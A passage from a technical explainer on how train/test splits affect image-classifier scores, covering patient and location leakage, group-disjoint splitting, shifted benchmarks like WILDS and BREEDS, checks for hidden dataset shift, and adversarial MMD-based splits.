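Both classifiers used features from a network that Albzour did not train further on the cells. Albzour did not test networks that were trained further, but expects them to show a larger gap because they could also learn how each person's cells look. Results on the Kaggle brain tumour scans do not support this. Keeping each patient's scans on the same side of the split lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.8 points for classifiers on fixed features and by 3.3 to 3.6 points for networks trained further.

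Splitting the images by person didn't make the leukaemia score a reliable predictor of results on new people, either. The same two kinds of classifier scored only 0.744 and 0.781 on a separate set of cells from 28 new people. Those images probably differ from the training images in other ways too.

### What the patient contributes

Switching to a patient-level split changes the test folds as well as the training set, so two studies from 2026 tried to isolate the effect of training on other images of the test patients.

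Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used 3,064 slices from 233 patients with one of three types of brain tumour. They found no exact duplicates. They trained four networks with five-fold cross-validation, either keeping all of a patient's slices in one fold or allowing them in several. Both versions had the same number of images of each tumour type in every fold and tested every slice once.

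Balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher for all four networks when each patient's images were spread over the folds. ResNet50, for example, went from 93.9% to 98.2%. Li and Oluwadare repeated the comparison for two of the networks with new splits and new random starting points, and the gap stayed between 3.1 and 4.7 points.

This gap is how much higher a paper's score on these scans would be if it split by slice instead of by patient. Recognising patients may not account for all of it. When a patient's slices can fall into any fold, each training set covers nearly all 233 patients, compared with about 186 when whole patients are held out. The network therefore learns from a more varied group of people, which could help it even on a slice from someone it has never seen. The malware experiments are consistent with this, since accuracy there depended on the number of distinct images in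 training.

In their second experiment, Li and Oluwadare kept the test slices fixed. They trained each network with other slices from the test patients, which they call siblings, and again with the same number of slices from other patients with the same type of tumour. The table shows how many points higher balanced accuracy was with siblings when every eligible test patient had some in training, with 95% intervals in brackets.

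| Network | Fold 2 | Fold 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | +5.9 (2.6 to 10.4) | +0.2 (−1.3 to 1.5) |
| DenseNet121 | +4.5 (0.7 to 9.3) | +1.9 (−0.2 to 4.4) |

Only the +5.9-point effect remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several effects. The effects vary too much between folds to establish a general size, though large variation is to be expected with fewer than 50 patients in a fold. Still, all four are positive, and their average of 3.1 points is about the size of the gap between the protocols.

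Li and Oluwadare also looked for a larger effect when more of the test patients had other slices in the training set, and found none. This is weak evidence against leakage, because they measured the benefit among just those patients, and there is no obvious reason why one patient's slices should become more useful when other patients' slices are also in the training set.

The sibling experiment rules out differences between test sets, and it compares a slice from the same patient with a slice from a stranger. It can't tell whether the network recognises the patient's anatomy, the scanner or the position of the tumour, because siblings share all of these. The networks could certainly use the surroundings. They reached a balanced accuracy of 80 to 93% on images with the tumour hidden, and only 36 to 48% on images showing the tumour alone. (Both kinds of image look unlike anything in training,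 so the figures are a rough guide.)

*Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to photographs of the retina. In a random split with 70% of the images in training, a test patient's other eye is in the training set about 70% of the time. The team set aside 500 test patients. For 362 of them, they replaced another patient's left-eye photograph in the training set with the test patient's own, and tested on the right eye. For the other 138, they kept both eyes out of training.

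One model had trained on the left eyes of patients whose right eyes were in the test set. The other had seen neither eye of any test patient. Both were tested on the same images. On the 362 right eyes, the first model scored 1.2 points higher in AUROC, averaged over eight diagnoses. On the eyes of the 138 patients neither model had seen, it scored 0.4 points lower, so it wasn't simply a better model. Its advantage on the right eyes ranged from 1.0 to 1.4 points across all three repetitions. The team tested one repetition for significance and found that chance could easily explain an effect of that size.

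The effect may be small partly because a patient's two eyes often have different labels. In this collection, 53% of the diagnoses apply to only one of the patient's eyes, so a model that recognised the patient and reused the other eye's label would often be wrong. By contrast, all slices from the same brain have the same label. Ullah and colleagues found a larger effect from a common labelling shortcut. Copying a patient's diagnoses to both eyes in training lowered the score by 2.7 points.

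### The same street twice

Images of the same place can leak between training and test sets, just as images of the same patient can. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines the two datasets most used for online mapping, in which a self-driving car uses its cameras and laser scanner to detect the road edges, lane dividers and crossings around it. Their creators split the recordings by time, which keeps the same passing car from appearing in the same position in both sets, but the recording cars drove the same streets repeatedly. In nuScenes, which covers about 5 square kilometres of Boston and Singapore, 85.5% of the test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the share is 41.9%.

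A model can then do well by recognising the street and reproducing the map it learned there. The same paper offers new splits that use separate neighbourhoods for training and test while keeping a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. These splits cut the two shares to 1.1% and zero. Some methods lost more than 45 points of mean average precision, a score that runs from 0 to 100. The ranking of design choices also changed. For example, training the network to estimate distances seemed to matter less than before.

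In satellite and ecological mapping, a common remedy is block cross-validation, which divides the land into blocks and holds out whole blocks for testing. The main objection is that it can underestimate accuracy. Suppose a ministry has labelled one satellite image in every square kilometre of a country, on a regular grid, and wants a model to label everything in between. Every unlabelled image is less than a kilometre from a labelled one. If the ministry tests the model on blocks 50 kilometres wide, most test images are many kilometres from the nearest training image. The score will probably be too low, because the model will never have to label images that far from its training data. A random split of the labelled images is much closer to the real task.

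Defenders of blocking can reply that labels are seldom evenly spaced. People collect them near roads, towns and research stations, and the model then has to label the areas in between. A random split is misleading in this case because nearly every test image has a close neighbour in the training set, while many of the images the model is later used on won't.

Both sides can be right, because accuracy depends on the distance to the nearest labelled image and the two tests contain different shares of near and far images. Suppose a model is 90% accurate within a kilometre of a labelled image and 70% accurate farther away. It would score 90% on a random split with only near test images and 70% on a blocked split with only far ones. If 60% of the country lies within a kilometre of a labelled image, the accuracy of the finished map is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%. Developers can measure these distances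 across the country before training and choose blocks that give the test images a similar spread.

### How to make a group-disjoint split

The rule from Baygin and colleagues, to split by whatever will be new in use, leaves some practical work.

1. Give every image a group, such as its patient, camera or street. Where the records are doubtful, check what happens if groups are merged. In the brain tumour collection, some patient codes differ only in their final letters, and ignoring those letters would merge 42 of the 233 codes into 18 groups. The collection's author advised treating the codes as separate people, but Li and Oluwadare had no hospital records to confirm it.
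2. Search for copies across groups, including mirrored and rotated ones, and merge any groups that share a copy. If patient A shares an image with patient B, and B shares another with C, all three belong together. Look at the largest merged group before going on, since a loose threshold can chain thousands of unrelated images into one.
3. Deal out whole groups, keeping the class proportions as even as possible. Rahman and Bagci (2026), in *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification*, did this with 5,300 dental X-rays from 3,243 patients. An exact balance may be impossible, because 1,293 of those patients had teeth in more than one class.
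4. Take the validation set from the training groups in the same way. Rahman and Bagci set aside a further 15% of each training fold, again by patient, to decide when to stop training. If validation images share patients with the training images, the developer will tend to choose the model that is best at recognising patients.
5. Only then make altered copies of the training images, scale the pixel values or select features, and use the training groups alone to set anything the data determine. If a developer rotates and crops the pictures before splitting them, versions of one picture will end up on both sides.
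6. Search the finished split once more for near-copies, and report how many groups each part contains as well as how many images, since the error bar depends on both.

Some models will be used on images related to the ones they were trained on, and a test that excludes such images would understate how well they work. For example, an office that receives the same printed forms every month benefits from a classifier that recognises the form. For that office, it is fair to put two invoices on the same form on opposite sides of a split, although Larson and Leach count this as leakage in RVL-CDIP. Similarly, a camera fixed above one junction will keep recording that junction. In such cases a test with related images is sound, as long as the developer reports that it includes them.

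A test set should contain about as many images related to the training images as the model will meet in use, and a random split can contain far more. A random split also allows the model to train on images that are newer than the test images, which no real system can do. With MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware, Larson and Leach trained a network on programs that had appeared by January 2020 and tested it on those from the following 16 months. Of these later programs, 2.3% had a near-copy in the training set, compared with 17 to 18% in random splits of the same size. Accuracy was 21%, compared with 45% for the random splits. Part of that drop is due to changes in the malware itself rather than to having fewer near-copies, but a company that wants to know how well its classifier will do on next year's malware needs a score that includes both effects.

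## How are test sets with a known shift built, and what do they show?

A group-disjoint split guarantees that every test patient or camera is new, but the new ones may still be much like the old ones. Developers who want to know how a model copes with a particular change, such as a move to another hospital, have to put that change between the training and test sets on purpose. They usually do this with metadata, the records that come with the images: which hospital prepared a tissue slide, which camera took a photograph, in what year a satellite passed over. They pick one of these fields, hold out some of its values for testing and train on the rest. (Where nobody kept such records, embeddings can take their place.)

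The shift between training and test data should be one that will occur when the model is used. Koh and colleagues consider it unrealistic to train a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and test it only on night ones, because anyone building a real detector would collect some night photos too. Training a tumour detector at a few hospitals and testing it at another is realistic, since labelled slides are expensive and nobody can collect them from every hospital.

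### Holding out cameras, hospitals and years

Koh and colleagues' WILDS benchmark contains ten datasets split by metadata, six of them image datasets. The table describes three. The familiar test images come from the same cameras, hospitals or years as the training images, and the shifted test images come from different ones.

| | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | Find tumour tissue in a patch of a slide | Name the land use in a satellite image |
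| Training set | 129,809 photos from 243 cameras | 302,436 patches from 3 hospitals | 76,863 images from 2002–2013 |
| Shifted test set | 42,791 photos from 48 other cameras | 85,054 patches from another hospital | 22,108 images from 2016–2018 |
| Measure | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy in the worst region |
| Score on familiar images | 47.0 | 93.2 | 58.3 |
| Score on shifted images | 31.0 | 70.3 | 32.3 |

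The scores belong to standard networks with ordinary training. All three fall a long way, but each fall has its own peculiarities.

For iWildCam, much depends on the measure. The F1 score of a species combines precision P, the share of photos given that label that really show the species, with recall R, the share of the species' photos that the model finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is an average over species, so an animal in only a handful of photos counts as much as the ocellated turkey, which appears in 8% of all photos. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because conservationists care most about rare animals. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photos are empty frames, and common species make up much of the rest, so a model can get much worse at identifying rare animals without losing much accuracy.

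The results also depend on which cameras are held out. Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to the splits at random and set aside another 32 for validation. On those 32, the same networks had lower accuracy (62.7%) but a higher macro F1 (37.4) than on the 48 test cameras. The validation cameras recorded fewer empty frames, and the two sets don't contain the same species. For estimating accuracy at a new camera, the test set of 42,791 photos is closer to a sample of 48.

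Camelyon17 has only one test hospital, which Koh and colleagues picked because its slides looked the most distinctive. The 23-point fall in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what happens at a typical new hospital. On the validation hospital, accuracy was 84.9%, about 15 points higher than on the test hospital, although they also used the validation hospital to decide when to stop training, which raises its score a little. The 93.2% accuracy on familiar patches is also somewhat inflated, because those patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches.

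Accuracy at the test hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the images. Someone who trained only one network could easily report 64% or 77%.

In FMoW, the training and test images come from different years, but all five world regions appear in both sets. Average accuracy fell from 59.7% on images from the training years to 53.0% on later ones. By far the largest drop was in Africa, from 69.1% to 32.3%. The drop in the table is only 26 points because it compares the worst region in each period, and Africa was not the worst on the earlier images. Koh and colleagues found large gaps between regions only when the years also changed, so testing either change alone would have missed the problem.

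These falls don't show how often a new source of images lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large fall. They left out BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes where a change of location made no appreciable difference to accuracy.

### How far have scores risen since?

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for shifted data. On the image datasets they mostly did no better than ordinary training, and on Camelyon17 one of them lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 59.5%.

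Larger pretrained networks have helped more. Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, an online list of results, shows a top macro F1 of 46 on the shifted iWildCam photos, compared with the original 31.0. FLYP, a method for fine-tuning CLIP (training the pretrained network further on the new task), achieved that score in 2022. A large network with ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.4, so network size and pretraining probably account for most of the gain.

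The list has no entries after August 2023. More recently, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compared fine-tuning methods on one medium-sized CLIP network. Its own method, SAE-FT, had the highest score on the shifted photos of iWildCam. It also had the highest worst-region accuracy on the later images of FMoW, but a simple penalty on how far fine-tuning may move the network matched it there. Because this comparison used only one network, it doesn't establish the best score current models can reach.

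Better fine-tuning methods raise macro F1 on familiar cameras as well as new ones, so the gap between the two has to be measured within one model. A score of 46 on new cameras therefore doesn't show that the gap has closed, even though it almost matches the original network's score on familiar cameras.

Neither comparison covers Camelyon17. The cause of its accuracy gap, differences in how hospitals stain their slides, is fairly well understood. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that closed the gap on a variant of the dataset by varying the stain colours during training, but developers can only do this if they already know what will change.

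Old and new results on these datasets should be comparable, because WILDS version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight datasets without changing the labelled data or the metrics, according to the WILDS website. However, papers don't always follow the original setup. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports plain accuracy on both iWildCam and FMoW, which can't be compared with macro F1 or worst-region accuracy. It also describes the FMoW test set as 17 held-out countries, whereas Koh and colleagues split the images by year and kept all five regions in every split.

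Some researchers take the test images from a separate collection. For example, *WildIng* (2026) trains on camera-trap photos from the Serengeti and tests on photos from the United States. This is a severe test, but the continent, the cameras and the people who labelled the photos all change at once, so a fall in the score is hard to trace to any one of them.

### Holding out kinds of dog

To isolate one shift, Santurkar and colleagues built BREEDS within ImageNet, where all the photos come from the same collection and were labelled by the same procedure. BREEDS uses ImageNet's own class labels, so it needs no extra metadata. It groups similar classes into a superclass, such as "bear". A network learns to name the superclass from some of the original classes and is tested on the others. In one version, it learns "bear" from sloth bears and American black bears and then has to recognise polar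 bears and brown bears.

WordNet, the dictionary of word meanings behind ImageNet's labels, groups umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings", though they look nothing alike. It also has 25 times as many entries under "dog" as under "cat". Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged its hierarchy by hand so that classes with a common parent look alike and categories at the same level are about equally broad. They then built four tasks from the new hierarchy, randomly dividing the subclasses of each superclass between training and test.

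To check that the tasks made sense, the researchers gave them to workers on Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw 20 training photos from each of two unnamed groups and then sorted 12 new photos between the groups. Workers did only slightly worse on the held-out subclasses than on the familiar ones, and in two of the four tasks the difference was within the margin of error. On the same two-way choices, the best network did better than the workers on familiar subclasses but worse on held-out ones.

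In the full tasks, networks lost 29 to 46 points of accuracy. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy. The number in each task's name is how many superclasses the task has.

| Task | Familiar subclasses | Held-out subclasses | Held-out, after retraining the last layer | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
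| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |

The last layer of a classifier turns an image's embedding into class scores. Santurkar and colleagues retrained only this layer on labelled photos of the held-out subclasses, keeping the earlier layers frozen, and recovered most of the lost accuracy. The frozen layers had not been trained on polar bears, yet their embeddings already separated polar bears from other animals well enough for a simple layer to label them. The accuracy figures may be slightly high because the team chose among 13 learning rates by their accuracy on the test images.

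Recovering the loss this way takes labelled photos from the new subclasses, so these are no longer held out. Retraining can also teach the network which objects belong to a category, which it can't always work out from their appearance. In Non-living-26, the training photos for "timepiece" show digital watches and stopwatches, and the test photos show digital clocks and parking meters. A network can recognise the features of a parking meter and still have no reason to call it a timepiece. Some of the loss therefore comes from missing information about what the category includes. The human results don't rule this out, because a worker with only two groups to choose from can put the parking meter with the watches just because it looks more like a watch than a skirt.

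Accuracy on held-out subclasses also depends on how much they differ from the training subclasses. Besides the random division, Santurkar and colleagues made one in which training and test subclasses were close together in the hierarchy, and one in which they were far apart. For "mammal", a near division might train on some hounds and test on others, while a far one might train on dogs and test on monkeys. Accuracy on familiar subclasses was about the same in all three divisions, but accuracy on held-out subclasses varied a great deal and was lowest for the far division.

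BREEDS makes it possible to know exactly what changed between the training and test images, but the shift is somewhat artificial. A bear detector, for example, would not normally be trained without any brown bears. WILDS uses more realistic shifts, such as testing on images from a new hospital, but the patients, scanners and stains may all differ at once, which makes it harder to tell which change affected accuracy.

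### Harder images or unfamiliar ones?

As with the wheat fields in the first section, held-out images may lower the score because they are harder for any model, not because they are unfamiliar. Write A(old → new) for the accuracy of a model trained on the old source and tested on the new one. The fall that researchers usually report then splits into two parts:

A(old → old) − A(old → new) = [A(old → old) − A(new → new)] + [A(new → new) − A(old → new)]

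The first bracket is the difference in difficulty, and the second is the effect of the shift. Either one alone may account for all of a large fall in accuracy.

Measuring A(new → new) requires a comparison model trained on the new, held-out source. Koh and colleagues rarely had enough images for that, so they used the compromise from the first section, mixing some of that source's images into the training set. The table shows the results for three datasets. RxRx1 consists of microscope pictures of human cells, and the network has to name the genetic treatment the cells received. The test pictures come from held-out batches of experiments.

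| Dataset and measure | Old source | New source | New source, with some of its images in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, average accuracy | 59.7% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
| FMoW, worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 35.9% | 29.9% | 39.8% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2% | 71.0% | 82.9% |

On FMoW, average accuracy fell by 6.7 points on the newer images. Replacing half of the training set with newer images recovered 4.4 of those points, so the shift accounts for at least that much. The other 2.3 points may come from the newer images being a little harder, from the comparison model having to learn both periods from the same number of images, or from both. In the worst region, accuracy fell by 26 points, and the same replacement recovered 16.3 of them.

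The usual comparison can also make a shift look too small, as it does in RxRx1. Accuracy fell by only 6 points from old batches to new ones, but a model trained on the new batches scored almost 10 points higher on them than one that was not. The drop was smaller because the new batches happened to contain a slightly larger share of a cell type that is easy for networks to classify. Some of the 10-point gap may come from the model learning features of individual wells, the small dishes that each hold one treatment, as well as features of the batch. Each well appears in two pictures, and the model was trained on one and tested on the other.

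For Camelyon17, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. This raised accuracy by about 12 points, roughly three times the standard error of the improvement with ten runs per setting. The improvement is good evidence that unfamiliarity caused much of the fall in accuracy at the test hospital. The remaining gap of 10 points does not measure how much harder this hospital's images are, because one slide can hardly represent everything a hospital produces, and because the patches used for comparison came from slides also used in training.

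The comparison is easier in BREEDS because the random division makes both sides about equally hard on average. Santurkar and colleagues also trained whole networks on the held-out subclasses, and these did better than networks with only the last layer retrained. After the last layer was retrained, accuracy on the held-out subclasses was about the same for the near and far divisions. The far subclasses were therefore not much harder to tell apart in themselves, and the extra drop in accuracy came mainly from their distance from the training subclasses.

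Sometimes the comparison model shows that the shift had hardly any effect. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between places. Training separate models for the groups and places with the worst results didn't reduce the differences, and those groups already made up more than 90% of the stops. The likely explanation is noisier data, possibly because of biased policing. Collecting more examples from those groups, the obvious remedy for a shift, would not have helped.

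No such comparison exists for iWildCam. Koh and colleagues argued that the training and test cameras should be about equally hard because more than 300 cameras were assigned at random, and that the 16-point gap was too large to disappear under a stricter test. That is plausible, but results differ between the validation and test cameras, so the size of the shift effect remains uncertain.

### Checking for a shift that nobody planned

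A split can also contain a shift by accident. A simple way to look for one is to train a second classifier to predict which part of the split each image came from. If the parts are random draws from one distribution, this classifier can do no better than chance on images it wasn't trained on, so higher accuracy means the parts differ in some way.

Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, applied this check to the official split of a widely used public collection of children's chest X-rays, labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". After they removed exact copies, the training pool had 5,190 images and the official test set had 618. They turned each X-ray into an embedding with a frozen ResNet-50 and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict whether each image came from the training pool or the test set. They used five-fold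 cross-validation, so every prediction was for an image the classifier hadn't trained on.

They summarised the result in two ways. The AUC is the AUROC of the previous section, applied here to telling test images from pool images, and guessing gives 0.5. The proxy distance, which they take from a 2010 paper by Ben-David and colleagues, is

d = 2(1 − 2e)

where e is the balanced error, or one minus the balanced accuracy, with the two parts as the classes. Guessing gives e = 0.5 and a distance of 0. A perfect classifier gives e = 0 and a distance of 2.

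| Comparison | AUC | Distance d | Balanced error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and test, all images | 0.697 | | |
| Pool and test, normal images | 0.898 | 1.226 | 0.19 |
| Pool and test, pneumonia images | 0.664 | 0.395 | 0.40 |
| The team's own training and validation sets | 0.542 | 0.117 | 0.47 |
| Pool and test, part labels shuffled | 0.503 | | |

The last column is calculated from the distance. For normal images, the classifier's error rate is e = (1 − 1.226/2)/2 ≈ 0.19, so it could place about 81% of them in the correct part, averaged over the two parts. The official test set is clearly not a random sample of the same normal X-rays.

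If one part contained a higher share of pneumonia cases, a classifier could use that difference to tell the parts apart and score an AUC above 0.5 on the whole collection. Checking each diagnosis separately removes this advantage. It also shows that the shift is much stronger among normal X-rays than the overall AUC of 0.697 suggests.

The comparison between the team's own training and validation sets checks whether the classifier is recognising patients instead of detecting a shift. If the cross-validation folds separate images of the same patient, the classifier can learn which part each patient belongs to and beat chance with no shift at all. Shuffling the part labels image by image doesn't expose this error, because it scatters a patient's images over both parts. The team's training and validation sets would expose it, because they keep all of a patient's images in one set. The AUC for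 that comparison was only 0.542, far too low for this error to explain the 0.898.

Copies of test images in the pool are an unlikely explanation too. Vangala and colleagues compared pixels directly and found no near-copies at their main threshold. A perceptual hash flagged 93% of the test set, but only because all chest X-rays have much the same layout. The researchers couldn't identify the cause of the shift because the collection has no records of how its makers acquired and selected the images.

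The AUC alone doesn't show whether a model will lose accuracy. It can be high because the classifier has found a harmless difference, such as a slightly wider black border. A low AUC can also mislead. When Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a network could barely tell them from the old ones, yet accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. The check is still easy to run, and the version that ignores the diagnosis needs no diagnostic labels, so a hospital could use it to compare its own undiagnosed X-rays with a model's training images.

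In this collection, the networks had trouble where the shift was largest. Eight pretrained networks, trained further on the pool, recognised 96% to nearly 100% of the pneumonia cases in the official test set but only 56% to 67% of the normal X-rays. This fits the partition result, although the threshold for calling an X-ray "pneumonia" also affects the balance between the two rates.

### Why pooling and re-splitting hides the problem

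If developers merge an odd-looking official test set with the training pool, shuffle and split again, the score can become less trustworthy, even though the new parts will pass the partition check almost perfectly. Vangala and colleagues ran an experiment that shows why.

Researchers trained a model to predict the diagnosis from properties of the X-ray file, without the image itself. These properties were the image's dimensions and shape, the file size, the bytes per pixel, the colour mode and the JPEG compression settings. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.992 in cross-validation within the training pool, but 0.496 on the official test set, no better than guessing.

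File sizes in the pool must differ between normal and pneumonia images because somebody stored or processed them differently, and the difference didn't carry over to the official test set. An image network isn't given the file size, but it could detect related traces, such as compression patterns in the pixels or the different distortions produced by squeezing X-rays of different shapes into the same square. Vangala and colleagues did not show that any network relied on such traces.

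Suppose a developer merges the two parts and draws a new test set at random. About 89% of its images will come from the old pool, where the file properties reveal the diagnosis. The model that never sees an X-ray would score above 90% on this test set, even if it still guessed on every image from the old test set. It would probably score higher, because it would now train on some of those images and could learn any file properties they share. The random split would give the training and test sets the same distribution, as intended, but both would contain the flaw, so the score would not reveal it.

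Published scores on this collection come from both kinds of split. Vangala and colleagues cite an accuracy of 93.7% from a study that pooled and re-split the images and 98.8% from one that used cross-validation on the pooled images. Their own vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 85.8% on the official test set. The studies also used different networks and training methods, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the split. A reader who saw only the three accuracies would still probably rank the models by them, without knowing that a model given no information from the lungs could score above 90% on one kind of test and no better than chance on the other.

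## How are adversarial splits built, and how much harder are they?

To hold out a hospital or a camera, developers need records of where each image came from, and those records often leave out important details. Napoli and White (2025), in *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift*, give the example of tumour slides, which look different depending on how the laboratory prepared the samples, though the records may name only the hospital. Developers can build an adversarial split without such records because they use the images themselves to decide the split.

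Developers run every image through a neural network to get its embedding and choose a way to measure the distance between two sets of embeddings. An algorithm then assigns each image to the training or test set so that the distance between the two sets is as large as possible, while the size of the test set and the share of each class stay fixed.

The class shares matter because the easiest way to make two sets of animal photos differ is to put all the cats in one and all the dogs in the other. A model trained on the first set would then fail on the second simply because it had seen no dogs. Larson and Shah had this problem with a classifier that names the object in each small patch of a photograph. One photograph can show several objects, so their splits did not hold the class shares fixed. Holding out whole clusters of photographs lowered the score from 75.5 to 23.2 out of 100, but 70%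 of the object patches in the test set belonged to classes that were almost absent from training. When each image has one label, the usual solution is to split every class separately and pool the results.

### Ways to choose the test images

Larson and Shah's library offers 14 adversarial methods. These five show the range:

- A whole-cluster split groups the embeddings with k-means, a standard clustering method, and keeps each group on one side. By default, the library makes ten clusters and fills the training set with the largest ones.
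- A low-density split tests on isolated images, which have few close neighbours.
- A far-from-centre split tests on the images farthest from the average embedding.
- A minimum-cut split links similar images, with stronger links for greater similarity, and looks for the division that cuts the least total strength.
- A minority-label split clusters all the classes together and tests on images whose label is unusual for their cluster, such as a few cats among many dogs. There may be very few of these, so one version adds the nearest remaining images until the test set is large enough.

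### The split that maximises MMD

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between the averages of two sets. Let φ be a function that turns an embedding f into a list of features, T the training set with n_T images, and V the held-out set with n_V images. Then

μ_T = (1 / n_T) × sum of φ(f) over T, and likewise for μ_V

MMD(T, V) = ‖μ_T − μ_V‖

In the simplest case, called a linear kernel, φ leaves the embeddings unchanged. Suppose four images have the one-number embeddings 0, 1, 9 and 10. There are three ways to split them into two sets of two. The within-set squares in the table are the sum, over both sets, of each point's squared distance from its own set's average.

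| Split | Averages | MMD | Squared MMD | Within-set squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {9, 10} | 0.5 and 9.5 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| {0, 9} and {1, 10} | 4.5 and 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| {0, 10} and {1, 9} | 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 82 |

The last two columns always add up to 82, the total of the squared distances from the overall average of 5 (25 + 16 + 16 + 25). This total is the same however the points are divided, so the split with the largest MMD has the smallest within-set squares, which k-means is designed to minimize.

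Napoli and White prove this for sets of any size. The total squares are the sum of the within-set squares and a between-set part,

n_T ‖μ_T − μ‖² + n_V ‖μ_V − μ‖²

where μ is the average of all n images. Because μ lies between the two set averages, at a point that depends only on the set sizes, the first distance is n_V / n times the MMD and the second is n_T / n times the MMD. The between-set part then simplifies to (n_T n_V / n) × MMD², which gives

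MMD² = n / (n_T n_V) × (total squares − within-set squares)

In the example, the factor in front is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1. Every permitted split has the same total and set sizes, so maximising the MMD is equivalent to k-means clustering with two clusters.

The table's last row shows a weakness of comparing plain averages. The sets {0, 10} and {1, 9} are different, but their MMD is 0. A richer φ can detect such differences, and nobody has to compute it directly. It is enough to have a kernel κ(f, g), a similarity score that equals the product of φ(f) and φ(g):

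MMD² = average κ within T + average κ within V − 2 × average κ between T and V

The averages within a set include each image paired with itself. Napoli and White test the linear kernel and a Gaussian one, κ(f, g) = exp(−γ‖f − g‖²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. With γ = 1, the squared MMD between {0, 10} and {1, 9} is about 0.63. The split into {0, 1} and {9, 10} still has the largest value, about 1.37. The link to clustering holds for any kernel, and the clustering method is then called kernel k-means.

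Their algorithm starts from an initial assignment and alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the distance from every image to the average of each set.
2. Reassign all the images at once so that the total squared distance is as small as possible, with a fixed number of images from each class in the held-out set.

The second step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. With two sets, this means ranking the images of each class by how much closer they are to one average than to the other, then splitting the ranking at the required number of images. Either cluster could become the held-out set, so the algorithm tries both and keeps the solution with the lower objective value. It repeats the two steps until nothing changes.

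The algorithm reaches the best split in one round if it starts from {0, 9} and {1, 10}, because 0 and 1 are closer to 4.5 while 9 and 10 are closer to 5.5. It can stop at the worst split if it starts from {0, 10} and {1, 9}, because every point is equally far from both averages and no reassignment lowers the within-set sum of squares. The algorithm always stops, because this sum never rises and the number of possible splits is finite. However, it may stop at a split that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so it is worth running from several starting points.

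The earlier *CLUSTERDATASPLIT* (Wecker, Friedrich and Adel, 2020) also fixed the size and class shares of the clusters, but improved the clusters by swapping two examples at a time. Napoli and White ran both methods 20 times on each of four domains. Their own method's results varied less from run to run, by a factor of 1.8 to about 1,000.

Fixing the class shares limits how far apart the sets can be. If the points 0 and 1 are cats, 9 and 10 are dogs, and each set needs one of each, the MMD can't exceed 1. To measure this limit, Napoli and White assigned invented class labels to 8,000 humpback whale recordings. The largest MMD they could reach fell from 0.221 with one class to 0.129 with 500, which was still far above the 0.001 of a random split.

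Scoring the similarity of every pair of images would take about 208 billion scores for the 455,954 tissue patches of Camelyon17, so Napoli and White compared all the patches with only 2,000 randomly chosen ones. If the Gaussian kernel's γ is too large, the similarity between any two different images is almost 0. The squared MMD is then about 1/n_T + 1/n_V for every split, so there is almost nothing to maximise. Napoli and White used γ = 1 throughout and later judged it a poor choice for long embeddings. They suggest setting γ to 1 divided by the length of the embedding instead.

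They designed the split for choosing between models, which a later section covers. The same procedure can produce a test set.

### How far do scores fall?

Larson and Shah compared adversarial splits on four image collections. They used 12,000 images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), and all 3,680 training images from Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds). They computed embeddings with three frozen networks, CLIP, DINOv2 (which learned from images without labels) and ResNet-50. For each split, they trained a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier, on the embeddings of 70% of the images and tested it on the rest. The table gives averages over the three networks and ten random seeds.

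| Split | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: balanced accuracy | 92.8% | 70.9% | 87.0% | 92.3% |
| Minority-label, grown to size: fall in points | 25.2 | 24.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 |
| Minimum-cut | 16.9 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 15.6 |
| Low-density | 12.7 | 24.2 | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Far-from-centre | 12.1 | 23.0 | 18.0 | 11.3 |
| Whole-cluster | 8.9 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 8.8 |
| MMD | 0.5 | 13.8 | 1.7 | 11.3 |

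On CIFAR-10, the same kind of classifier scores from 67.6% to 92.3%, depending on the adversarial split. Two control splits, which Larson and Shah expected to behave like random splits, changed accuracy by at most one point on these collections.

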